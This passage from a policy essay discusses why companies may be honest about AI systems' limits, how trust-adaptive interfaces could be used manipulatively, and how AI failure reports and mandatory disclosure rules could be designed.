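Companies can also have commercial reasons to be honest. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because it could be liable for the resulting mistakes. Passi and colleagues warn that people who form wrong expectations of a product may eventually lose trust and abandon it. These incentives are weaker when users never discover the errors, so regulators have a reason to require independent tests in a common format. A company that chooses its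 own test could pick one with few rare questions.

The same conflict affects interfaces that adapt to users' trust. A developer could use supporting reasons to persuade doubtful users but never show confident users the reasons for doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason condemn this kind of manipulation and recommend telling people when an AI is estimating their trust.

### Candour about failures

Some people want companies to publish every serious failure, because the public cannot judge risks it never hears about. One objection is that the most open company may suffer for it while a less careful rival looks safe. Disclosure could also lower trust in safer systems, since Longoni and colleagues found that people readily generalize from one algorithm to others.

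Two changes to failure reports would reduce this problem without hiding failures. The reports could state how many tasks the system performed and how closely the developer monitored them, so readers could compare failure rates instead of counts. They could also name the other products that use the faulty model, so readers would have less reason to doubt unrelated ones.

A legal duty to report that applies to every large developer also makes candour less damaging, because no company is alone in reporting. California's anonymised summaries protect companies further, but they prevent people from seeing which companies are safer and trusting those more. Naming the companies would solve this, but they might then interpret "critical" more narrowly and report less.
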